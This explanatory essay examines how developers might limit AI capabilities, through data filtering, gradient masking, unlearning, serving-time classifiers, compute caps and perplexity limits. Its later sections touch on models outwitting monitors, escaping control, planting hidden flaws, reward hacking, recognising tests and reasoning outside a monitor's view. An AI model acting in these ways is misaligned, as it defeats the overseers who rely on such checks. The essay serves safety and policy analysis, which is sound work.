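Yudkowsky's warning that a general system has no separate modules for different subjects rests on the claim, made on Arbital, that skill in a particular domain often comes from more general machinery. If so, a designer cannot simply give a system different levels of ability to think about cars and about planes. Suppose a company wants a system that designs superb cars but is useless at designing planes. To design cars, the system needs to understand mechanics, materials, engines and airflow, and it needs a way to search through possible designs. It would need much of the same to design planes. Removing its knowledge of airflow would make both its planes and its cars worse.

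Yudkowsky thinks that some capabilities may separate naturally, which would make some limits easier to impose than others, but that a designer has to understand the system's internal processes well enough to know which capabilities these are. He thinks proposals to make an AI safe by leaving out "drive" or "emotion" don't meet this requirement, because they presumably assume a different kind of mind from the standard model of an agent that chooses whatever best serves its goals.

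Drexler starts by distinguishing the ability to learn from existing competence, a distinction the word "intelligence" tends to hide. People call a child intelligent because of how well the child learns, and an expert intelligent because of what the expert can already do. If a drug stopped an expert from forming long-term memories, the expertise would remain. AI developers routinely separate the two by using a learning algorithm to train a system that does not contain the algorithm, and each version they release can be a fixed piece of software.

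On this view, general intelligence is the ability to develop new capabilities, and the development process can have it while each product stays narrow. If translation, theorem proving and aircraft design come from largely distinct systems, as Drexler expected, Yudkowsky's problem does not arise, because nobody has to adjust a single system's ability in two subjects separately. A company could use the same general methods to train one system to design cars and, if it wanted, another to design planes.

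AlphaFold and the hurricane model are good examples of what Drexler had in mind, because general learning methods produced both. Today's language models fit his distinction less well. Their weights can stay fixed after release, but a user can paste in the manual for an unfamiliar machine and the model can often answer questions about it. The product therefore has some ability to learn, and may pick up a subject in use that was missing from its training.

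The experiments by Michaud and colleagues support Yudkowsky's view of what training produces by default. Even parity tasks with no bits in common often ended up sharing neurons, and the Llama model showed no sign of a Python module. The experiments also suggest that the sharing is partly an accident of training, because some networks kept the two families apart and the group penalty separated them in others. Such a penalty can help when two skills merely share neurons, but not when one skill is part of the other. If a network computes the 16-bit composite by first computing the four small parities, as Michaud and colleagues suggest, no pruning can remove the parity for switch A and keep the composite. Cars and planes fall between these cases, because they require some of the same knowledge and some that only one of them needs.

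The results are more encouraging for Drexler about narrow products than about how to make them. A small network can keep a skill that its developers first trained in a larger one, so the final system can be narrower than the one it came from. But if the skill depends on easier skills that nobody can list, someone may have to train the broad system first. The narrow product is then cheaper to run and perhaps safer to release, but a developer who worries about the broad system has still had to build it.

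Michaud and colleagues end with the question underlying the disagreement, which is whether a general model's abilities come from many task-specific circuits or from a single algorithm that it applies to everything. Developers should in principle be able to move the separate circuits they want into a smaller model, but if there is a single algorithm, a narrow system as strong as a general one could be hard to build. The random-pruning result fits both possibilities, because separate circuits could each extend across the whole network. Better evidence for separate circuits would be a pruned model that wrote Python as well as the original, had lost its knowledge of history and chemistry, and did not regain it after brief retraining.

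## Removing a chosen capability from a general model

Developers who want a general model to be bad at one subject have to define that subject, called the forget domain. The subjects the model must stay good at make up the retain domain. Developers usually separate the two by labelling training data, so a wrong label either leaves part of the unwanted ability in the model or removes something useful.

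Even familiar subjects are hard to define precisely. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine from language models while keeping biology. They counted virology, neurology and human physiology as medicine, but not psychiatry, epidemiology or pregnancy, mostly based on what was in the exams they planned to use as tests. Another team could reasonably have chosen differently, and a model without anything they counted as medicine might still be able to answer many questions about treating depression.

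The line is harder to draw for dangerous subjects, where the same fact can help a vaccine designer and an attacker. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep hazardous biology out of a language model. They used an existing test, WMDP-Bio, as the target instead of writing their own definition. Its questions cover biology related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They warn that developers who set a precise boundary for a real product usually leave grey areas that people can exploit.

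### How labelling errors weaken the bound

A filter's recall is the share of the unwanted text that it catches, and its precision is the share of what it catches that is unwanted. The simplest filter that O'Brien and colleagues built removed every document containing at least two of 6,178 biological terms, which a language model had picked out of research papers. On the team's test documents it had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%, and it removed a little over 8% of the documents in the main training set.

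Suppose a filter with those scores removes 8% of a body of text. About 44% of what it removes is unwanted, so it rightly removes about 3.5% of the text and wrongly removes the other 4.5%. The filter catches 98% of the unwanted text, and the 2% it misses is about 0.07% of the whole. The training set had about 410 million documents, so the filter would miss nearly 300,000 of them.

The filter's precision on web data is probably worse than the test suggests, because about 36% of the test documents were on the unwanted topics, a far higher share than on the web. When the team used a language model to classify about 75,000 web documents that the keyword list had flagged, it classified only 11% as on topic. If that share held for everything the filter removed, it rightly removed just under 1% of the training set, along with more than 7% that was harmless. The recall figure is also uncertain, because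 the web sample contained only flagged documents and so could not show how many on-topic documents the list had missed.

Much of the harmless text that the first filter flagged only mentioned a disease. O'Brien and colleagues also tried sending flagged documents to a second filter, a small trained classifier set to remove anything even slightly suspicious. The two filters together still removed a news report on oil prices that mentioned a new COVID-19 variant, an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short, and a question about protecting software from being copied.

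Developers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. The second filter gave each document a score between 0 and 1, and the team normally removed anything above about 0.01. With the threshold raised to 0.5, the filter removed 2% of one dataset instead of about 5%. A higher threshold keeps more text about basketball, but it also lets through more of the biology the filter was meant to catch. No threshold avoids both errors unless the classifier improves.

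### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues tested what such an imprecise filter does to a model by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in how the team filtered the training data. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers scored separately | Average on general tests |
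|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list, with the classifier added for the final stage of training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 25% on either biology test. In the second, the model never saw the four possible answers together, and the researchers counted the answer it gave the highest probability as its choice. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on that test. Their general scores hardly changed, so mistakenly removing several per cent of the training text did little measurable damage, though the team cautions that it may have had effects that standard tests miss.

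The multiple-choice scores stayed well above chance, but this may reflect flaws in the test more than knowledge in the models. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original WMDP-Bio, and three other language models could all answer about a third of its questions correctly when shown only the choices. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those questions, but some clues probably remained. To confirm that a model doesn't know a subject, a developer therefore needs a test that a model can't pass without that knowledge.

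### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole documents to filter out medical text either loses a lot of ordinary text or leaves a lot of medical text behind, whatever threshold the developer sets. Rathi and Radford's document classifier marked 18% of their training documents as medical, but about half the tokens in those documents were not medical. Many of the other documents also contained medical text, and only about 23% of all documents had no medical tokens.

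Rathi and Radford therefore labelled each token separately. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that researchers can often describe in words. They found 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. A token next to a medical one only had to activate one feature weakly, so that the label would cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. They then trained a smaller classifier on these labels and ran it over the full training set. The classifier used the words both before and after each token, because "virus" can be a medical or a computing term depending on its context.

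The simplest way to use the labels is to change the pretraining loss:

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ mₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. In the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter and drove home in the rain," the model still receives every word as input, but it isn't trained to predict "inserted the catheter." It is trained as usual on "drove home in the rain." In a stricter version, called removal, the researchers also replaced the medical tokens with a blank marker, so the model never saw those words but had to process sentences with gaps.

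The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The largest one trained with token removal predicted medical text as badly as a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. In a separate comparison at 521 million weights, token filtering raised the loss on medical text as much as document filtering did, but harmed performance on biology text less.

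Prediction loss is a slightly unfair measure here because masking acts on it directly. Rathi and Radford therefore also gave the largest models two sets of medical exam questions, and the filtered models scored near chance. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a form of food poisoning, one filtered model answered bullying, peer pressure and social media. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities.

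These results depended on good labels. When the researchers flipped some labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing far more text and training a larger model, which can learn the permitted subjects from what is left, but this made the models somewhat worse at everything. Leaving the first 40% of training unfiltered also made the filter about ten times less effective.

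Rathi and Radford tested whether a model that knows no medicine is harder to control, since it might not recognise the medical questions it should decline. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents learned the distinction badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

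Their explanation is that the model only has to distinguish the kind of text it was trained on from the kind it was not. This fits the finding that the token-filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer can train such a model to decline all medical questions, but would struggle to make it discuss headaches while declining questions about viruses.

### Confining a capability to weights that can be deleted

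Filtering fails whenever the labels miss something, because the model still learns from the missed text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called selective gradient masking that tolerates some misses. Before training, the developer sets aside a small part of every layer for the forget domain. In the paper's larger model, this part was 64 of 4,096 neurons and one of 32 attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. The developer then sorts the training text into three groups and treats each differently.

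| Training text | While the model makes its prediction | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently labelled as the forget domain | The whole network runs | Only the set-aside weights |
| Confidently labelled as the retain domain | The set-aside weights count as zero | Only the other weights |
| Everything else | The whole network runs | All weights |

The first rule stops the main network from learning anything from labelled text on the unwanted subject. The second trains the main network to work without the set-aside part. When training ends, the developer changes the set-aside weights to zero, which deletes whatever they had learned.

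The third rule makes the method tolerant of labeling errors. Suppose the labels miss a document on the unwanted subject, so that it goes into the last group and can change any weight. By then the set-aside weights already handle that subject, and Shilov and colleagues found that such text mostly changes those weights and affects the rest less. Deleting the set-aside weights therefore removes much of what the model learned from the missed document.

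They tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain, so they had perfect labels and could degrade them by a chosen amount. In one run, they left about 144 million tokens, or 20% of the Spanish, unlabelled. After the deletion, a model with 64 million weights performed as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the missed material had leaked into the main network. With filtering, the model learns from all of the missed material. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. With perfect labels, however, the method removed Spanish no better than filtering did, and the model's English was slightly worse.

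A second experiment trained models with 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia, with biology as the domain to forget. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, which made natural mistakes, and articles on other topics also contained some biology. The team compared masking with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They converted losses into computation to make them easier to interpret, so a penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 38% less computation.

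| Method | Penalty in biology | Penalty in medicine, chemistry and environment | Penalty in general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% (a gain) |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% (a gain) |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | About 6% |

Masking removed the most biology and reduced general knowledge by about 6%. Both filters improved general knowledge, because the team used the same amount of computation on the remaining text, so general knowledge was more than 6% lower with masking than with filtering. The loss in neighbouring subjects was much larger. Masking preserved more chemistry and medicine than the strict filter but far less than the weak one. These subjects correspond to the knowledge of airflow in the earlier example of a company that wants superb cars and no planes.

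With this method, a developer can also get two models from one training run, the full network for trusted users and the network after deletion for everyone else. In the standard version, the full network was also poor at biology, with a penalty of 85%, because so few weights had been free to learn it. Looser masking cut that penalty to 30%, but it also lowered the penalty after deletion from 99% to 88%.

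*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a later design with a similar trade-off. The design gives each restricted subject its own small add-on module beside a large core network. The developer can let text on a restricted subject change the core some of the time, which makes the model better at the subject but leaves more of that knowledge in the core when the module is removed.

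### Why removal after training tends not to last

Training a finished model a little more so that it loses one ability, which is called unlearning, would take much less computation than training a new model. In O'Brien and colleagues' multiple-choice tests on hazardous biology, where low scores were the aim, unlearned models scored slightly lower than models trained on filtered data. But abilities removed by unlearning tend to return after small further changes to the model, sometimes when nobody is trying to restore them. Rathi and Radford conclude that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it.

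This is probably because unlearning mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge and leaves much of the knowledge in place. An unwanted skill partly recovered in the pruned networks of Michaud and colleagues, which may be a small example of the same effect. A model that never learned the subject must learn it from the beginning.

This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge for more than ten times as long as unlearned ones. Shilov and colleagues found a sevenfold advantage for selective gradient masking. In Rathi and Radford's largest model, token removal lasted 13 times as long as unlearning, but document filtering lasted only 1.5 times as long. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered documents but found a much larger advantage, so the advantage evidently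 depends on the filter, the model and the unlearning method.

Filtering is not permanent either. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied networks that learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at those proteins and barely affected their performance on others. Someone with access to the removed data could restore nearly all the lost performance for under $80 of computing time, even in the largest model. Most of the data for these models is public, but O'Brien and colleagues think good data on truly dangerous subjects would be much harder to assemble. They note that creating the WMDP tests and their datasets cost more than $200,000.

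Developers might make an unwanted subject harder for a model to relearn by combining filtering with training against the subject during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text and, at intervals, added steps to raise the loss on medical text. At one billion weights, a model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone. The extra steps still require someone to decide which text is medical.

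### From test subjects to dangerous ones

The researchers in these experiments removed Spanish, medicine, encyclopedia biology or the answers to a fairly harmless test, rather than the ability to build a weapon, partly because models small enough to train repeatedly have too little dangerous ability to measure. Medicine is also convenient to remove because it has its own vocabulary and journals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. A model can produce insults without specialist facts, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why filtering out toxic text has given less durable results than filtering out science.

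Some dangerous abilities may not come from a separate body of training text that could be removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of hacking, which draws on much of the same knowledge as defending a computer system. Filtering out all of that knowledge would leave the model unable to find the flaws its users need to repair.

The largest model in O'Brien and colleagues' study had 6.9 billion weights, and the leading commercial models are far larger. Encouragingly, Rathi and Radford found that filtering had more effect as models grew. Maiwald and colleagues found the same in protein models of up to 3 billion weights, and they report that *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* showed it in language models of up to 5 billion. But larger models also learn more from each example, so at some size the few documents that a filter misses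 might be enough to teach the capability. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English pages, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through them. They think the trend could reverse.

A model that reasons well and knows chemistry, physics and general biology might also derive some of the knowledge a filter removed. Rathi and Radford make a related point about labels. Their classifier detects medical knowledge in text, but some text may improve medical ability without containing medical knowledge.

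The protein models offer some evidence on this. Maiwald and colleagues gave their largest filtered model extra practice at predicting how changes to a protein affect it, using only non-viral proteins. On viral proteins, this closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model in one set of tests and 33% in another. Some of that gain probably came from general practice at the task, since the same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead. Increasing model size alone recovered less. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only about a third as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, while matching them on other proteins. However, these models do not reason in words, and nobody has run the equivalent test on a language model that can think through a problem for hours.

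Information supplied during use is a more immediate problem. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave their models a passage containing the answer to each one. The filtered models did well, because filtering had removed facts but left their reading ability intact. Unlearning made models worse at using such passages, and combining it with filtering gave better protection than either alone. No combination resisted every attack the team tried.

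O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find a passage with a search tool, its user could probably have found it too. The model may then add little, but it adds more if the user could not have understood the passage or connected it with twenty others. A company that runs its own model can let it read a library on the restricted subject when it serves trusted users, and withhold the library for everyone else. The company loses this control once people can download the model and choose what it reads.

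## Limiting a general system and measuring the limit

A company that serves a model from its own computers can control which questions reach the model while leaving its abilities intact. This requires no retraining, and the company can move the boundary after release. Anthropic set this kind of limit on Claude Fable 5, and independent testers measured some of the limit's drawbacks.

### Claude Fable 5's classifiers

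Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and gave Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how these safeguards work. Classifiers check each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the engineering of AI models. A flagged prompt never reaches Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Customers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal unless they have chosen to let Opus 4.8 respond.

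The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, the combined score was 93.18% and ranked second. When every refusal counted as a failure, the score was 55.56% and ranked 94th. The same change lowered the score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The limit therefore had a severe effect in a few subjects and almost none elsewhere, which is roughly how a bounded capability profile should look.

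The classifiers drew that boundary very crudely. The 37.62-point gap consists of questions that they blocked and Opus 4.8 then got right, so they blocked more than a third of the test. Presumably few of the questions would help anyone make a weapon, because they are exam questions. If so, almost everything the classifiers blocked was harmless, and their precision on this test was close to zero.

Precision can be low in ordinary use too, because dangerous requests are rare. Anthropic reported that the safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. Suppose they trigger in 4%, one session in 10,000 is dangerous, and the classifiers catch every dangerous one. Then they flag 400 of every 10,000 sessions, and 399 of those are harmless. A company may still accept this if one missed request could do enormous damage. Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively, knowing they would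 catch some harmless requests, so that it could release the model safely and quickly.

In August Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but kept blocking work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Being able to loosen blocks this way is an advantage over data filtering, because a developer who had filtered biology out of the training data could not have restored it without more training.

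Safeguards on one subject can also lower performance on others. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, compares Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, which has identical weights. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of tasks done by typing commands to a computer. The post attributes the loss to cybersecurity safeguards that interfered with unrelated tasks. It also reports that in Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. Routing requests on a blocked subject to a fallback model lowers the system's ability in that subject only to the fallback model's level.

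### Restricting a system to one subject

Anthropic's classifiers block a few named subjects and allow everything else. Many companies want the reverse. A bank, for example, would want its mortgage assistant to discuss only mortgages. Nobody has to list the dangerous subjects in advance under this kind of rule.

Someone still has to decide which questions fall within the permitted subject. A customer may ask a mortgage assistant whether to fix an interest rate before a divorce comes through, or whether old solvent drums buried in a garden will put off a lender. The second question is about mortgages, but a useful answer includes some chemistry. A rule that excludes all chemistry turns this customer away, while a looser rule lets a patient user move from property questions to chemistry.

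Rathi and Radford's filtered models had learned little medicine and could decline medical questions because the questions were unlike their training data. A general model has trained on all these subjects, so restricting it depends on recognising what each request is about.

Long tasks make this harder because they move between subjects. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests models on long pieces of work, evaluators found that the safeguards blocked Fable 5 on about 35% of tasks, sometimes switching to Opus 4.8 partway through. This figure is not directly comparable with the 5% of sessions, because the test probably contains more science than most people's conversations. But one flagged step is enough to interrupt a long task, and a task with fifty steps gives the classifiers many more chances to make a mistake than a single question does.

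A limit also has to cover the software around the model, which, as Mateusz points out, can extend or reduce the whole system's capabilities. Software can extend them by letting the model plan, use tools and act repeatedly, or reduce them by monitoring the model's reasoning and blocking some actions.

External controls give developers something to adjust after training, but they work only if the model is too weak in certain ways to get around them. A monitor, for example, is little protection against a model that can predict what the monitor will miss. Developers therefore have to establish by some other means that the model has those weaknesses.

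### The Bounded AI proposal

Mateusz's proposal for "Bounded AI" starts by limiting the system's own abilities. Let c be a system's capability profile, which lists its level of ability in every domain. Let U be the set of profiles useful enough to deliver a large part of the benefits people hope for from superintelligence, and let D be the set of profiles that could cause a catastrophe nobody could interrupt. The aim is to build systems whose c lies in U but outside D, a region Mateusz calls the Goldilocks Zone. Mateusz conjectures that this region contains systems able to deliver the key benefits.

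The conjecture is plausible because danger often comes from a combination of abilities. For example, a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs needs to read the scientific literature, use search tools and design experiments. It does not need to be good at persuading people or at the computer engineering that would let it copy itself to another machine. Without those two abilities, it could be superb at chemistry and still have trouble escaping control.

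It could still produce a disastrous drug, so the proposal also limits effects within the chosen domain, for instance by having a trustworthy outside party check each experiment before it runs. If developers are unsure whether a system lies outside D, they would also have to show that operators could notice harmful effects and stop them in time.

The proposal runs into trouble in what Mateusz calls high-risk domains, where the abilities that bring great benefits are hard to separate from those that could do unacceptable damage. In software engineering, the clearest example, the system has to be good at writing and testing software but unable to plant a hidden flaw deliberately. A programmer who can find subtle security flaws knows what one looks like, so no capability profile is high on writing and testing software but reliably low on planting flaws. A good programmer and a saboteur differ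 in their intentions, which a limit on capabilities does not change.

High-risk domains are common, as Mateusz acknowledges, and include medical research, self-driving cars and psychotherapy. Mateusz also rules out domains where the possible damage is large and people's understanding is poor, such as automated research on AI safety, apart from subtasks that people can reliably check. These exclusions cover much of the work people most want advanced AI to do.

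Some of the evidence for the proposal is also out of date. In early 2025, Mateusz pointed out that language models had so far had a limited effect on the economy, and that o1 could answer doctoral-level questions but not play perfect noughts and crosses. These gaps were accidents of training, and nobody had a way to preserve them. Within about a year, general models were settling open problems in mathematics. AlphaFold, another of the examples, remains much stronger evidence, but it doesn't need to use language. The proposed AI surgeon would need to discuss an operation with a human doctor, and language ability has so far come with a great deal of other knowledge.

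### Capping computation

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* defines the AI systems to avoid by only three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow systems that are strong in one or two of these but prevent developers from combining high levels of all three. AlphaFold is highly capable but narrow, and it takes no actions. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A chatbot that only answers questions can be general and intelligent with little autonomy.

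A rule against combining the three properties is easier to apply than a list of every ability, but autonomy is the easiest of the three to add later. Without changing the model's weights, a programmer can put a chatbot in a loop, give it a web browser and a bank card, and let it act on its own answers. The rule therefore has to cover what customers build as well as what developers release.

Aguirre also proposes hard caps of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. Computation is attractive as a limit because people can count it. Training a large model takes many specialised chips, which few companies make, and an inspector can estimate how many operations the chips have performed without understanding the model.

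A fixed cap on training computation becomes less restrictive as training methods improve, because the same amount of computation then produces a more capable model. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports this in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Aguirre's training cap is ten times as high, so it would not have stopped any of those models. AI safety laws in California and New York also use 10²⁶ as a threshold, and Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10²⁵.

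Governments could keep lowering the cap as methods improve, but to know how far, they would need some other way to measure how capable a model a given amount of computation can now produce. They could also limit the total computation a company spends on making its models more capable, as Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*. They would then have to define which work counts toward the limit. Counting all of a company's work would be simple and hard to evade, but it would also restrict safety research. Westover and Sheffield instead exempt some activities. They think the boundary is too fuzzy for anyone to classify every activity correctly, and they would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that makes models more capable.

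### Perplexity as a shared limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring the model more directly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a network to predict a very large body of data. Perplexity measures how well that process has worked.

An example with two models that each predict three tokens shows what the number measures. The table gives the probability each model assigned to the token that came next.

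| Next token in | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| A chemistry paper | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| A contract | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A computer program | 1/8 | 1/2 |

For both models, the three probabilities multiply to 1/64. The cube root of 1/64 is 1/4, so both have a perplexity of 4. This average doesn't show that Model A is better at chemistry and Model B is better at programming. If the finding that Lourie and colleagues rely on is right, models trained on the same data to the same loss may not differ in this way, but rival companies train on different data.

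The score also depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. If a model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, its perplexity on that word is 4. If another model splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, the whole word still has a probability of 1/4, but the perplexity is 2. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) lists this among the reasons regulators would struggle to compare companies.

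Pachocki wants developers to adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to pass a limit until they understood their models' behaviour well enough and had better tools for monitoring it, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity does not hit a ceiling as quickly as most tests do, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which might give early warning of abilities that nobody has yet thought to test.

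OpenAI published scores for 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest model. They are pretraining losses, the logarithm of perplexity, since perplexity itself cannot be lower than 1. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

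In an OpenAI essay of November 30, *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the essay gives no number for the first limit and does not say who would check that companies kept to it.

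Choosing that number would be hard, because developers cannot tell from a model's loss what the model will be able to do. Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. A developer can therefore forecast that the next model will reach a loss of 0.70 without knowing whether a model with that loss would be dangerous.

### Kaplan's reply

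Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) praises loss as a research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit. He compares loss with Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. 机器之心 gives some of the figures.

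| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The two companies' losses are on different scales, so losses can be compared only within the same company. The capability scores are not perfectly comparable either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration.

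Kaplan's first objection is that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The three Claude Sonnet models have almost the same loss, but the last scores 10.5 points higher than the first. The OpenAI figures are a bigger problem for a limit based on loss, because a limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

This is a conclusive argument against using loss alone. But Pachocki had asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so the disagreement is only about how much weight to give loss alongside tests of the finished model.

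The second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. Companies usually have reason to exaggerate how good their models are, but a limit gives them reason to understate it. A developer could raise the measured loss by changing the last stage of pretraining, or by training towards a slightly different objective, without weakening the final model after reinforcement learning. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so this would cost the company almost nothing. By contrast, a company that wanted to lower its score on a broad set of benchmarks would have to sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor would be more likely to catch that lie than a manipulated loss.

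Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which might be less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and heavy training on a badly designed one can teach a model to raise its score in ways nobody intended. Anthropic ran automated tests for misaligned behaviour on four models that had gone through later training at the same time. The smallest model, Haiku 5.5, had the worst score (3.19), and the strongest, Fable 5.2, had the best (2.67).

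The evidence covers only four models, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of recognising that it was being tested, which might explain some of its good behaviour. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. Kaplan accepts this finding but expects monitors to improve along with the models.

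Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add scores from finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026) similarly argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that progress in monitoring new models and AI's share of the work of building them deserve at least as much attention as performance scores.

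None of these limits would produce a bounded capability profile. Loss and the capability index each measure a system's overall level with one number, so a limit on either restrains vaccine design and weapon design together. That may suit OpenAI and Anthropic, which say they worry about losing control of very capable systems, but it doesn't help a developer who wants a model to be excellent at vaccine design and bad at weapon design.

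### Showing that a system cannot do something

Whichever measure developers choose, a limit requires evidence that a system's ability stops somewhere, and this evidence is becoming harder to get. The research group METR rates models by how long their software tasks would take a human programmer. According to Understanding AI, GPT-3.5 could do tasks of about 30 seconds by this measure, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, could do tasks of about three hours. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving quickly and getting harder to measure.

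No test can locate a limit above its hardest task, so when a model passes nearly every task, evaluators need harder ones to find its limit. To measure how hard a two-week task is, they may have to pay several skilled people to do it, and a stronger model may come out before they finish.

There is also a basic asymmetry between showing that a model can do something and showing that it cannot. One honest success settles the first. A failure may only mean that the model failed this time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attempts is

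(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds at a task 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing 100 attempts in a row. An evaluator who saw this could easily conclude that it lacks the ability. But someone who can recognise a success and is willing to try 300 times has a 95% chance of getting one.

More attempts do not help if every attempt uses a poor method. OpenAI's o1-ioi scored far higher on the informatics olympiad problems once the team dropped its hand-built strategy and allowed many more submissions, so the lower score was well below the same model's upper limit. Better instructions, new tools or a little further training can also raise a model's score. Evaluators cannot try methods that nobody has invented yet, so they can only report that the model failed under the best conditions they managed to arrange.

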